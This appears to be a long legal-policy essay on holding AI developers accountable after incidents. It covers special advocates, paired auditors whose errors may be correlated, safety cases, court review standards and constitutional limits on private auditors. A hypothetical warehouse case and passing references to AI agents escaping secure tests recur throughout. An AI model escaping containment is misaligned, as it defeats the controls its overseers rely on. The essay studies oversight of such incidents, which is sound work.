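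A British inquiry recently considered whether victims need their own representative in closed hearings. It is examining whether the British authorities could have prevented the 1998 car bombing that killed 29 people in Omagh, Northern Ireland. Most of the survivors and families taking part asked for security-cleared lawyers to represent them when the inquiry heard secret evidence. The chair refused in *The Ruling on the Participation of a Special Advocate in Statutory Inquiries* (Omagh Bombing Inquiry, 2025). He held that the law on inquiries did not allow for such lawyers, that the inquiry's own lawyers could ask the families' questions just as well, and that paying for both would duplicate work. Northern Ireland's High Court dismissed a challenge to his decision in 2026, according to Irish Legal News' *NI High Court*.

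The chair's reasoning depended on the families and the state not being opponents, since everyone was there to help establish the facts. British law also bars such an inquiry from ruling on anyone's civil or criminal liability. The same argument would be fairly convincing for an AI investigation that only established what had happened. It fails once the investigator also decides whether to excuse the developer, because the victim and the developer then want opposite answers.

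### When the victim can't see the evidence

Some evidence about an AI incident, such as a log that shows how to break out of a secure test, will be too dangerous to show to a victim. British courts have dealt with a similar problem since 1997 by using special advocates, who are independent lawyers with security clearance. In a closed material procedure, the judge can rely on secret evidence that one party never sees. A special advocate sees it on that party's behalf, argues that the government should disclose more of it, and challenges whatever remains secret.

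A special advocate isn't the party's lawyer in the usual sense. She takes no instructions from the party and, once she has seen the secret material, generally can't discuss the case freely with them. Lord Bingham, a senior British judge, pointed out in a 2007 ruling that clients ordinarily tell their lawyers about the weaknesses of the witnesses against them, as *Closed material procedures in English family law* (2017) recounts. Suppose a secret log records that an AI agent entered the warehouse's system through a former employee's account. The owner might know that she had closed that account a year earlier, which would suggest that the log was wrong or that someone had altered it, but her special advocate couldn't ask her about it.

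In the Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022), the retired judge Sir Duncan Ouseley concluded that nearly all of the civil cases he reviewed could not have gone ahead properly without the procedure, because the older rule excluded secret evidence, whichever side it helped. In one case, campaigners against the arms trade won an appeal because of evidence they weren't allowed to see. But none of the damages claims he listed had reached a defended trial. Many settled after the special advocates had learned how strong the secret evidence was, and he thought these lawyers should have a much larger role in the negotiations.

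#### Pressure on special advocates

The excluded party has to trust a special advocate he can't instruct. In the early terrorism cases, some detainees refused to take part, partly because the Attorney General, who appointed the advocates, was also the chief legal adviser to the ministers detaining them. Since about 2005, the excluded party has almost always chosen the advocate from a list of security-cleared lawyers.

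Even a well-chosen advocate depends on the government for secure computers, storage and staff. The High Court judgment in *Al-Libi v Home Office & others* (Chamberlain, 2026) describes a case in which this dependence caused serious problems. Rachel Toney was a special advocate for a Guantánamo detainee who accuses British intelligence agencies of complicity in his torture. She had kept secret files from a similar case and used them to win rulings on what the government had to disclose.

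At 2:08 p.m. on January 20, 2026, a government security officer emailed her to say that his team would collect the files that day. She replied that she was out and asked for another time, but he had already left and didn't see her message. His team arrived soon after three. Her office's staff let the team in, and the team went through her safe, took the files and deleted a folder from her secure laptop. One member of the team also belonged to the legal team that represented the government against her client. Lawyers at the intelligence agencies had also discussed reporting her to her regulator.

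Mr Justice Chamberlain found no unlawful entry and no improper motive for wanting the files back. He also found that there had never been any basis for suggesting she had acted improperly, and that the episode was likely to damage confidence in the system. The government apologized, and the judge ordered the return of the files.

Money has been a problem too. *Secret Justice* (2024), on the UK Human Rights Blog, reports that in April 2024, 25 special advocates, most of those then practicing, refused to take new cases until the government fixed long-standing defects in their support. Their pay scale dated from 2001. The government later said it was acting on 16 of Ouseley's 20 recommendations, but critics quoted by the Law Gazette called some of its pledges mere statements of intent.

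An AI version should therefore keep the developer away from the advocate's files, computer and budget. A developer may insist that she read everything on its own machines, which would let it see which logs she opened and prepare its answers.

#### The American surveillance court

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court hears requests to spy on people who don't know about the requests and so can't oppose them. The process can go badly wrong even with experienced judges. In 2016 and 2017 the court approved four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. The Justice Department's inspector general later found at least 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications.

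A 2015 law had already given the court access to outside experts called amici curiae, or "friends of the court". The court must designate at least five, according to EPIC's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC)*. It normally appoints one when a case raises a new or significant question of law, unless it decides that an appointment isn't appropriate. *Amici Curiae in the FISA Courts* (2021) studied the declassified decisions from the first five years and called the record "mixed at best". The court had appointed nobody in several cases that seemed to raise obviously new or important questions.

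Amici can affect the outcome when their involvement is automatic. Since a 2024 reform, they have commented on every annual certification under Section 702, a program for collecting foreigners' communications without individual warrants. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reports that their involvement led to added restrictions on disclosing information about Americans during border vetting.

An amicus advises the court and represents nobody, so this design depends on the judge wanting to hear objections. An amicus also mainly addresses legal questions, whereas the Page applications contained factual errors, and disputes over AI incidents will often be factual too. A law that borrowed this idea should require the appointment of an outsider whenever an auditor proposes to excuse a serious incident, rather than leave that choice to the auditor, and should let the outsider check the evidence.

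### Two auditors working separately

A second auditor can provide opposition without anyone having to argue for one side. In the most detailed version, the final phase of ARI's plan, the developer picks one auditor and the government assigns another for each of five fields of risk, including cyberattacks and loss of control. If the two examinations differ markedly, the review can lead to a special examination, and the government decides who was right. Government examiners also keep doing some examinations in every field, partly so that they can repeat an auditor's work.

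Both auditors know that a comparison could expose careless work. Over time, the comparisons would also show whether developers pick lenient auditors. With five developers and five fields, the government would have 25 pairs of results from each round. If the auditors picked by developers gave the more favorable result in 20 of those pairs, that would be hard to explain by chance.

ARI designed this to check compliance with a safety framework, and it would need changes before auditors could use it to judge excuses. The blueprint doesn't define a "marked" difference. Two honest auditors could easily disagree about whether the risk to the warehouse was 5% or 10%, so it would be better to compare narrower findings, such as whether the developer knew of an earlier escape.

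ARI would also halt further development or deployment while the adequacy of a safeguard is in dispute. This would protect the public in the meantime, but it could cost a developer millions of dollars a day, which might make an auditor hesitate to start a dispute.

#### How much a second auditor adds

Two auditors who miss the same fault won't disagree, so nothing will prompt a review. The value of the second auditor therefore depends on how often they make the same mistakes. If each misses a fault with probability p, and r is the correlation between their errors, then:

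chance that both miss it = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

A correlation of 0 means that one auditor's mistake tells you nothing about the other's, and a correlation of 1 means that they always miss the same faults. Suppose each auditor misses a real fault 20% of the time:

| Correlation | Both miss it | Only one misses it, so they disagree | Both find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 32% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 16% | 72% |
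| 0.9 | 18.4% | 3.2% | 78.4% |

If every disagreement leads to the right answer, a second auditor with independent errors reduces missed faults from 20% to 4%. At a correlation of 0.5, it reduces them only to 12%, half the improvement, because when one auditor misses a fault, the other also misses it 60% of the time. Frequent agreement is a poor sign of quality, since the auditors agree most often in the bottom row of the table, where the second one catches the fewest additional faults.

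Reviews will sometimes be wrong too. If a quarter of them wrongly side with the auditor who missed the fault, the total share of faults missed rises to 12% with independent errors and 16% at a correlation of 0.5. Careful developers would also face more reviews. If each auditor wrongly faults 10% of careful developers, and these errors are independent, at least one auditor will wrongly fault 19% of them.

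#### Why auditors make the same mistakes

Two auditors who receive the same incomplete data will probably miss the same things. If two teams had investigated the Hugging Face attack using only the transcripts OpenAI supplied on the first two visits, both could have missed the falsified records.

Shared methods have a similar effect. Auditors who follow the same checklist will miss whatever it omits, and in a field this small, many will have trained at the same few organizations. Some faults are also hard to find. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that different people, working separately, had written to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

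AI tools could raise the correlation further. Two auditors who use the same model to read millions of words of logs, as the Hugging Face investigators did, will share its errors. Switching to another company's model offers limited protection. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025 and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

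The second auditor should request its own data, use different tools, have people read a random sample of the logs, and file its findings before it sees the first auditor's report. It might also help to have it start by assuming that the developer was at fault, because it would then look for different things. But this would bias the auditor, so its conclusion should carry less weight.

### Attacking the excuse claim by claim

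An auditor's report can bury a weak step in 80 pages of reasonable prose. Engineers in the nuclear, rail and offshore oil industries often have to set out their reasoning more explicitly, in a safety case. This is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer could argue for an excuse in the same way. In the warehouse case, its main claim would be that it took reasonable care, and it might rest on four others:

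- Nobody at the company had reason to think that an agent could escape.
- The risk of this kind of damage was about 5%.
- The network barrier would have cost $150,000.
- No cheaper precaution would have reduced the risk much.

Challengers could then dispute each claim or the evidence for it. One might produce a message in which an engineer reported an earlier escape. Another might show that a $5,000 change to the firewall would have worked. The developer would answer each objection in writing, and the decider would record whether the claim still held. If the excuse required all four claims, it would fail if any one of them did.

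Breaking the argument into separate claims also shows how uncertain the whole is. If the four claims are independent and each is 90% likely to be true, the chance that all four are true is about 66%. That is enough if the developer has to show that its excuse is more likely than not to be valid, but probably not enough if it needs clear and convincing proof.

The challengers could be the victim's experts, the appointed advocate or outside researchers. A bounty of, say, $20,000 for each objection that defeats a claim would give researchers a motive. Software companies use bounties in the same way to reward people who find security flaws. Bounties would also attract many trivial objections, so someone would have to screen them.

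A safety case can be worthless if nobody seriously challenges it. In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared a safety case for it, with another company as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the work had missed the dangers that caused the fire, largely because the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe. An auditor who assumes that an AI developer generally acts responsibly could likewise accept a bad excuse.

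The developer also decides which claims to include, and a missing claim is harder to notice than a false one. The warehouse developer might not mention that it could have postponed the test. Challengers should therefore be able to add questions that the developer has to answer.

### Published dissents

A panel of three can build some opposition into the decision by letting a member who disagrees publish her reasons. She has seen all the evidence and heard the discussion, so she can identify where the majority's argument is weak. Members of the National Transportation Safety Board can do this when they disagree with a crash report. After an AI incident, a dissent would give the victim's lawyer arguments to start from and show a court that the question was close.

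Dissents are less informative when the parties choose the panel. In 2010 the arbitrator Albert Jan van den Berg reviewed about 150 decisions in disputes between investors and governments, in which each side usually appoints one of three arbitrators. He found 34 dissents, nearly all by the arbitrator whom the losing side had appointed. If the developer picked one member of an AI panel, that member's dissent in the developer's favor would therefore be weak evidence, much weaker than a vote against the developer.

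A dissent also comes after the panel has stopped collecting evidence, so it can't make up for a question nobody asked. And a member who hopes for future appointments may prefer to go along with the majority. The rules should at least stop the developer from cutting a dissent more heavily than the main report, and let a dissenter say publicly that cuts have removed something important.

### Cost, delay and leaks

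Brundage and colleagues estimate that a second audit thorough enough to detect negligence would cost $1 million or more. Suppose half of the incidents that reach an auditor involve real fault, auditors miss 20% of faults, and reviews settle every disagreement correctly. One auditor would then wrongly excuse 10% of all incidents. Two would wrongly excuse 6% if their errors had a correlation of 0.5, or 2% if their errors were independent. If a wrong excuse blocks the victims' claims, a $1 million second audit is worthwhile only when those claims exceed $25 million with correlated errors, or $12.5 million with independent ones. Keeping the auditors' data and methods separate makes their errors less correlated, so a second audit becomes worthwhile for smaller incidents.

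Opposition also takes time. Ouseley found that closed procedures significantly lengthen a case, mainly because of arguments about what to disclose. The special advocates blamed the government for the delays, and the government blamed the special advocates' requests. An AI advocate who starts on the first day will cause less delay than one who starts after the auditor has written a draft. A deadline for each round of questions would also reduce delay.

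Every extra reader could leak a trade secret or a working method of attack. Secure rooms and penalties for disclosure reduce that risk. A subtler problem is that an advocate who works on several cases may recognize, from having seen one developer's logs, that another developer is hiding something similar. Chamberlain concluded that a special advocate can't use secret documents from one case in another without permission from the court or the party that supplied them. A private system has no court to ask, and a developer would rarely agree, so the law should name a judge or official who can decide.

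The warehouse owner's $2 million claim is too small to justify most of these measures. Even if the two audits' errors were independent, a second audit would cost far more than the $160,000 it would save victims on average in cases like hers. An advocate on a modest fixed fee might be worth paying for. Otherwise, the cheapest way to give the developer an opponent is to leave the owner free to sue.

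## Review by courts after a private finding

If the warehouse owner sues after an auditor has excused the developer, the judge has to know how much of the auditor's work the court may redo. American law offers three main standards:

- De novo review. The court decides everything afresh and gives the earlier decision no weight.
- Clear-error review. The court accepts the earlier findings of fact unless it has a "definite and firm conviction that a mistake has been committed". It still decides questions of law for itself.
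- Arbitration-style review. The court steps in only for serious misconduct, such as fraud or bias.

### One mistake under three standards

Suppose the auditor excused the developer because it put the prior risk at 5%, when the evidence supported 10%. At 10%, leaving out the network barrier was negligent. Whether the excuse survives depends on the standard and on why the auditor went wrong:

| Why the auditor got it wrong | De novo | Clear error | Arbitration-style |
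|---|---|---|---|
| It read an ambiguous log as showing no earlier escape | Overturned | Survives | Survives |
| It overlooked an engineer's message that plainly described an earlier escape | Overturned | Overturned | Survives |
| It decided that following industry custom was a complete excuse, so it barely looked at the risk | Overturned | Overturned, as an error of law | Survives |
| The developer had faked the logs | Overturned | Overturned | Overturned, if the owner finds out in time |

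The table assumes that a court gets the right answer once it looks, which hindsight bias makes less than certain.

Clear-error review would probably miss a lot, because risk estimates depend on many small judgments like the one in the first row. The Supreme Court held in 1985 that when the evidence permits two views, choosing either one can't be clear error.

Arbitration-style review would miss much more. Under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, a court can set aside an award for fraud or corruption, evident partiality, misconduct such as refusing to hear important evidence, or because the arbitrators exceeded their powers, but not for an ordinary mistake. In a 2013 case, the Supreme Court held that an arbitrator's reading of a contract stood "however good, bad, or ugly". The losing side also has only three months to challenge an award, so a developer that hid a damaging log for four months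 might keep its excuse unless a court extended the deadline.

A standard of review matters only if someone asks for review. The developer won't challenge a finding that excuses it, and a federal court will hear a challenge only from someone with a concrete injury. When an agent escapes and does no damage, there may be no such person, so the finding would be final in practice. A statute could fix this by letting a public official appeal.

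### Users and outsiders

Courts review arbitration awards lightly because the parties chose arbitration. For users of AI products, that choice may amount to clicking "accept" on the terms of service. In September 2025 a Texas mother told a Senate hearing that Character.AI had forced her family's case into arbitration because her son had accepted its terms at 15. She said the terms limited the company's liability to $100. The company denied claiming that limit in her case. Minors can usually cancel their contracts, but adults are generally bound by an arbitration clause even if they never read it.

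The warehouse owner never agreed to arbitrate, even by clicking. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the Supreme Court wrote, "It goes without saying that a contract cannot bind a nonparty." A cook in that case had agreed to arbitrate disputes with his employer, but the federal agency that enforces discrimination law could still sue on his behalf because the agency itself had not agreed to arbitrate. By the same reasoning, a state attorney general could probably sue a developer even if all its users had signed arbitration clauses.

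An outsider can agree to a private decision after the accident. By then she knows what she has lost and can compare the offer with a lawsuit, so her consent means much more than a user's click. She might well accept a neutral decision within three months rather than wait three years for a trial. If she refuses, only a statute could make the private finding bind her, and the Constitution limits what that statute could do.

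### Giving public power to private bodies

The private nondelegation doctrine bars the federal government from handing public power to a private body without supervising it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) describes the two coal cases on which the doctrine mainly rests. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that let the largest coal producers and the miners negotiate wages and hours for their whole district, because it let companies regulate their competitors. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), the Court upheld an amended version of the law, under which boards of producers only proposed prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

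The supervision can be light. *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) concerned a private nonprofit whose projections help set the charges that telecom companies pay into a public fund. The challengers complained that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rubber-stamped the projections. For the Court, it was enough that the projections couldn't take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given".

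Federal appeals courts disagree about whether a private body can enforce federal rules. In 2020 Congress authorized a private Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority to propose national rules on doping and racetrack safety and help enforce them. The authority can open investigations, impose fines and sue. In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit ruled that this enforcement power was unconstitutional because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can reverse a penalty only at the end of the process, when the penalty may already be in force and the accused may have settled. The Sixth Circuit upheld the law because an administrative law judge, and potentially the FTC, can review the authority's sanctions. It added that the FTC could make a rule requiring the authority to ask permission before it acts.

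Parties in both cases have asked the Supreme Court to decide, and their petitions were pending in early September. The federal government defends the law. *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026) describes the authority as proposing rules and assisting the FTC.

People may rarely use a right to public review. According to SCOTUSblog, Texas told the Supreme Court in 2024 that the authority had issued over 2,000 rulings on racetrack safety and taken more than 375 doping and medication actions, but that an administrative law judge had reviewed sanctions in only 13 cases. Texas was attacking the law, and many of the rulings may have been too minor to contest, but the figures are still a reason not to treat a right of appeal as supervision.

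In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit held that FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, couldn't expel Alpine Securities through a fast-track proceeding before the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had a chance to review the decision. The court's reason was that expulsion would have forced Alpine to close its securities-trading business, which a later review couldn't reverse, as the Yale Journal on Regulation explained. FINRA then changed its rules to require SEC review first. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in June 2025, and a district court has since dismissed Alpine's broader constitutional challenge, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*.

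The FRONTIER Act's main arrangement looks fairly safe under these rulings, because an IVO reports its findings and the Commerce Department decides what to do. A federal law that let an IVO's finding end a victim's claim at once would be much more vulnerable. Requiring an official's signature might solve the constitutional problem, but *Consumers' Research* doesn't require the official to study the file carefully. The federal doctrine doesn't restrain states, but they must respect due process, and many have similar doctrines of their own.

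Private auditors could also be challenged over how their directors are appointed. Berry (2026), in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*, argues that when Congress gives government power to a private body, that body's directors must be appointed in the same way as federal officers. For the most senior officers, that means nomination by the president and confirmation by the Senate. If courts agreed, Congress could still use private auditors as advisers, but auditors with federal power would become something close to a federal agency.

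### The right to a jury

The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in most federal suits for money. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the SEC couldn't impose fines for securities fraud through its own judges, because the claim and the penalties closely resembled those that juries had traditionally handled. The right to a jury is even clearer in a negligence suit for damages. The amendment doesn't apply in state courts, but nearly every state constitution has a similar guarantee.

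A nonjury decision can still come before a jury trial. On June 4, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the FCC, which had ordered AT&T to pay $57 million for failing to protect customers' location data. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the order was not binding. If AT&T had refused to pay, the Justice Department would have had to sue and prove everything again to a jury, which would have given the FCC's conclusions no weight. AT&T would have owed no penalty or interest for refusing, and the FCC couldn't have used the unpaid order against it in other matters.

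A law on AI incidents could copy this. An auditor would issue a finding, and a victim who disagreed could ignore it and go to a jury. To stay clearly within the ruling, the law shouldn't punish her for doing so, for example by making her pay the developer's legal fees.

An auditor's finding may also carry some weight at trial. In *Ex parte Peterson* (1920), a dispute over payments for coal, the Supreme Court let a trial judge appoint an auditor to examine the accounts and report on them. The jury could treat the report as correct unless someone presented evidence against it. But the judge had chosen that auditor, and both sides could still call witnesses.

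A Supreme Court case about a New Jersey farm will test when federal agencies can order back wages and fines without going to court. The Labor Department had ordered the farm to pay both over its treatment of temporary foreign workers. The Third Circuit held that the department had to sue instead, because Article III of the Constitution gives judicial power to the federal courts, according to Agri-Pulse's *H-2A case bears on Labor Dept enforcement authority*. The justices seemed divided at the argument on November 10, according to NPR's *Supreme Court seems split over federal agencies' ability to fine* (2026). If the farm wins, private auditors will be even less likely to be allowed to decide such claims themselves. A win for the department might not help them much, because the Court has long treated immigration as an exception to the Article III requirement.

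### Due process for claimants

The Supreme Court has sometimes allowed private decisions to stand with little or no review by courts. In *Schweiker v. McClure* (1982), it let hearing officers chosen by private insurers make final decisions on some Medicare claims. The insurers were paying claims with federal money, so they had no financial stake in refusing them. *Thomas v. Union Carbide* (1985) concerned a law that let the government use one pesticide company's safety data to approve a rival's product. If the companies couldn't agree on a price for the data, an arbitrator set it, and courts could review the arbitrator's decision only for "fraud, misrepresentation, or other misconduct".

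These are the best precedents for a final private finding, but both involved rights that Congress had created as part of a federal program. The warehouse owner's right to sue for negligence comes from state common law, so neither case shows that a private body could permanently reject her claim.

A later court hearing doesn't always make up for a biased first decision. In *Ward v. Village of Monroeville* (1972), an Ohio mayor judged traffic cases while fines supplied much of the village's revenue. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that drivers were entitled to a neutral judge from the beginning, even though they could get an entirely new trial in another court. But in *Concrete Pipe v. Construction Laborers Pension Trust* (1993), it let possibly biased pension trustees calculate what a departing employer owed, because their demand was more like a bill than a judgment and a neutral arbitrator would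 hear any dispute. An auditor chosen by the developer could therefore probably give an opinion before a court heard the case. If that opinion became binding unless the victim appealed, the auditor's role would look more like the mayor's, and the right to appeal might not be enough to make the process fair.

### The right to a court in Europe

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles everyone to a fair and public hearing before "an independent and impartial tribunal established by law" in any decision about their civil rights. The Convention binds 46 countries, including Britain and all the members of the European Union.

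A private or professional body can make the first decision. In *Albert and Le Compte v. Belgium* (1983), a case about doctors disciplined by their professional association, the European Court of Human Rights held that such a body must either comply with Article 6 itself or be subject to review by a court with "full jurisdiction". The reviewing court doesn't always have to rehear the whole case. In *Bryan v. United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court accepted a narrower review of a planning inspector's findings because the inspector was an expert and had followed a fair procedure.

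People can waive some of these rights by agreeing to arbitration, but only if they had a real choice. The speed skater Claudia Pechstein had to accept the Court of Arbitration for Sport or give up her career, so in 2018 the European Court held that the arbitration had to meet Article 6 in full. In July 2025, the European Court went further in a case brought by the runner Caster Semenya, faulting the Swiss courts for reviewing a sports arbitration too lightly. The reviewing court has to be especially rigorous when one side has no choice about arbitrating and the dispute concerns fundamental civil rights.

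The warehouse owner had even less choice than an athlete. A European law that bound her to an auditor's finding and let courts check only for fraud would almost certainly breach Article 6. Clear-error review might be enough if the auditor were independent and gave her a proper hearing. Article 6 mainly protects access to a court for rights that national law already recognizes, so a law that narrowed developers' liability for everyone would be more likely to comply.

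### Deference to well-run audits

Courts could also trust an audit because it was done well. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes "deference to audit" for government agencies that use AI, for instance to decide benefits claims. The agency would keep a file on each system, covering its purpose, data, test results, known weaknesses and every significant change. It would monitor the system in use and get independent confirmation that it had met the audit standards. A court would then presume that the technical parts of the agency's decision were reasonable. A challenger could still win by finding a specific flaw, such as a bias that the agency's tests had missed.

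Caputo argues that judges can tell whether an agency validated an air pollution model properly, even if they can't tell whether the model uses the right settings. If the agency were asked to explain the AI's output instead, it might give a plausible story that has little to do with how the system produced that output. One audit can also support thousands of decisions. Caputo accepts that the proposal fails if the cost of audits rises as fast as the complexity of the systems.

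The same argument is tempting for AI developers, since judges can't examine a frontier model either. But several things would have to change first:

- Courts already review many agency decisions only for reasonableness, while juries decide negligence suits without deferring to the defendant. A legislature or the courts would have to create the presumption.
- Caputo relies on audit units inside agencies, backed by government auditors and inspectors general. A developer would need an auditor that it didn't choose.
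- The agency's file becomes part of the record in court, and challengers' experts can see confidential parts under a protective order. Victims would need the same access.
- The audit would have to cover the conduct in dispute. Tests of a model's performance say little about a manager's decision to run it without a network barrier.
- A court can send a flawed decision back to the agency. A victim who loses because of a flawed audit may get nothing, so she would need a way to reopen her case.

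Even with these changes, the presumption should cover only technical findings, such as the auditor's estimate of the risk. Caputo warns about "value laundering", in which officials hide a political choice behind a technical system.

The Supreme Court may not be receptive to deference to audits, since in 2024 it stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of the law. Caputo thinks such deference could survive because courts would be checking compliance with written procedures, not trusting expertise. That is plausible for agencies, but judges who hesitate to defer to public officials seem unlikely to start deferring to private auditors without a statute.

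### The loss of precedent

If a private body's decision to excuse a developer is final, no court rules on the case. Had the tug and barge owners in *The T.J. Hooper* gone to arbitration, as shipping companies often do, courts might never have had the ruling they still cite when a whole industry is careless. Ramakrishnan wants judges to develop negligence law for AI step by step, which they can do only if cases reach them.

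Private bodies have little reason to fill the gap in precedent. In 1979 William Landes and Richard Posner pointed out that the parties pay a private judge to settle their own dispute, while a clear precedent mostly benefits people who pay nothing for it. A developer might even pay extra to keep the reasons for a finding secret.

Settlements depend on what each side expects a court to do, so a single appeals court ruling on an escaped agent could guide hundreds of them. Even *Garcia*, which settled, left a published ruling that other families' lawyers can now cite. The usual argument that courts wouldn't lose much because most suits settle anyway is therefore only partly right. Trials are so rare that losing a few of them matters more.

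Lawsuits also keep some information out of the public record. Ramakrishnan argues that the fear of liability discourages developers from investigating new risks and disclosing what they find. A private body that published its reasoning could reveal more than a confidential settlement does, and could develop something like precedent. Domain-name panels often follow one another's published decisions, and WIPO summarizes the views they share. But these panels have thousands of similar cases to learn from, and courts don't have to follow their decisions.

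English arbitration law has a partial solution. Unless the parties have opted out, the losing side can ask a court for permission to appeal on a question of law. The court can grant permission if the arbitrator was obviously wrong, or if the question is of general public importance and the arbitrator's answer is open to serious doubt. An AI law could likewise send new legal questions to a court, such as whether a developer owes anything to a company whose only loss was the cost of investigating a break-in. The court would answer in public, and the private body would apply the answer. Victims and public officials would need the right to raise such questions.
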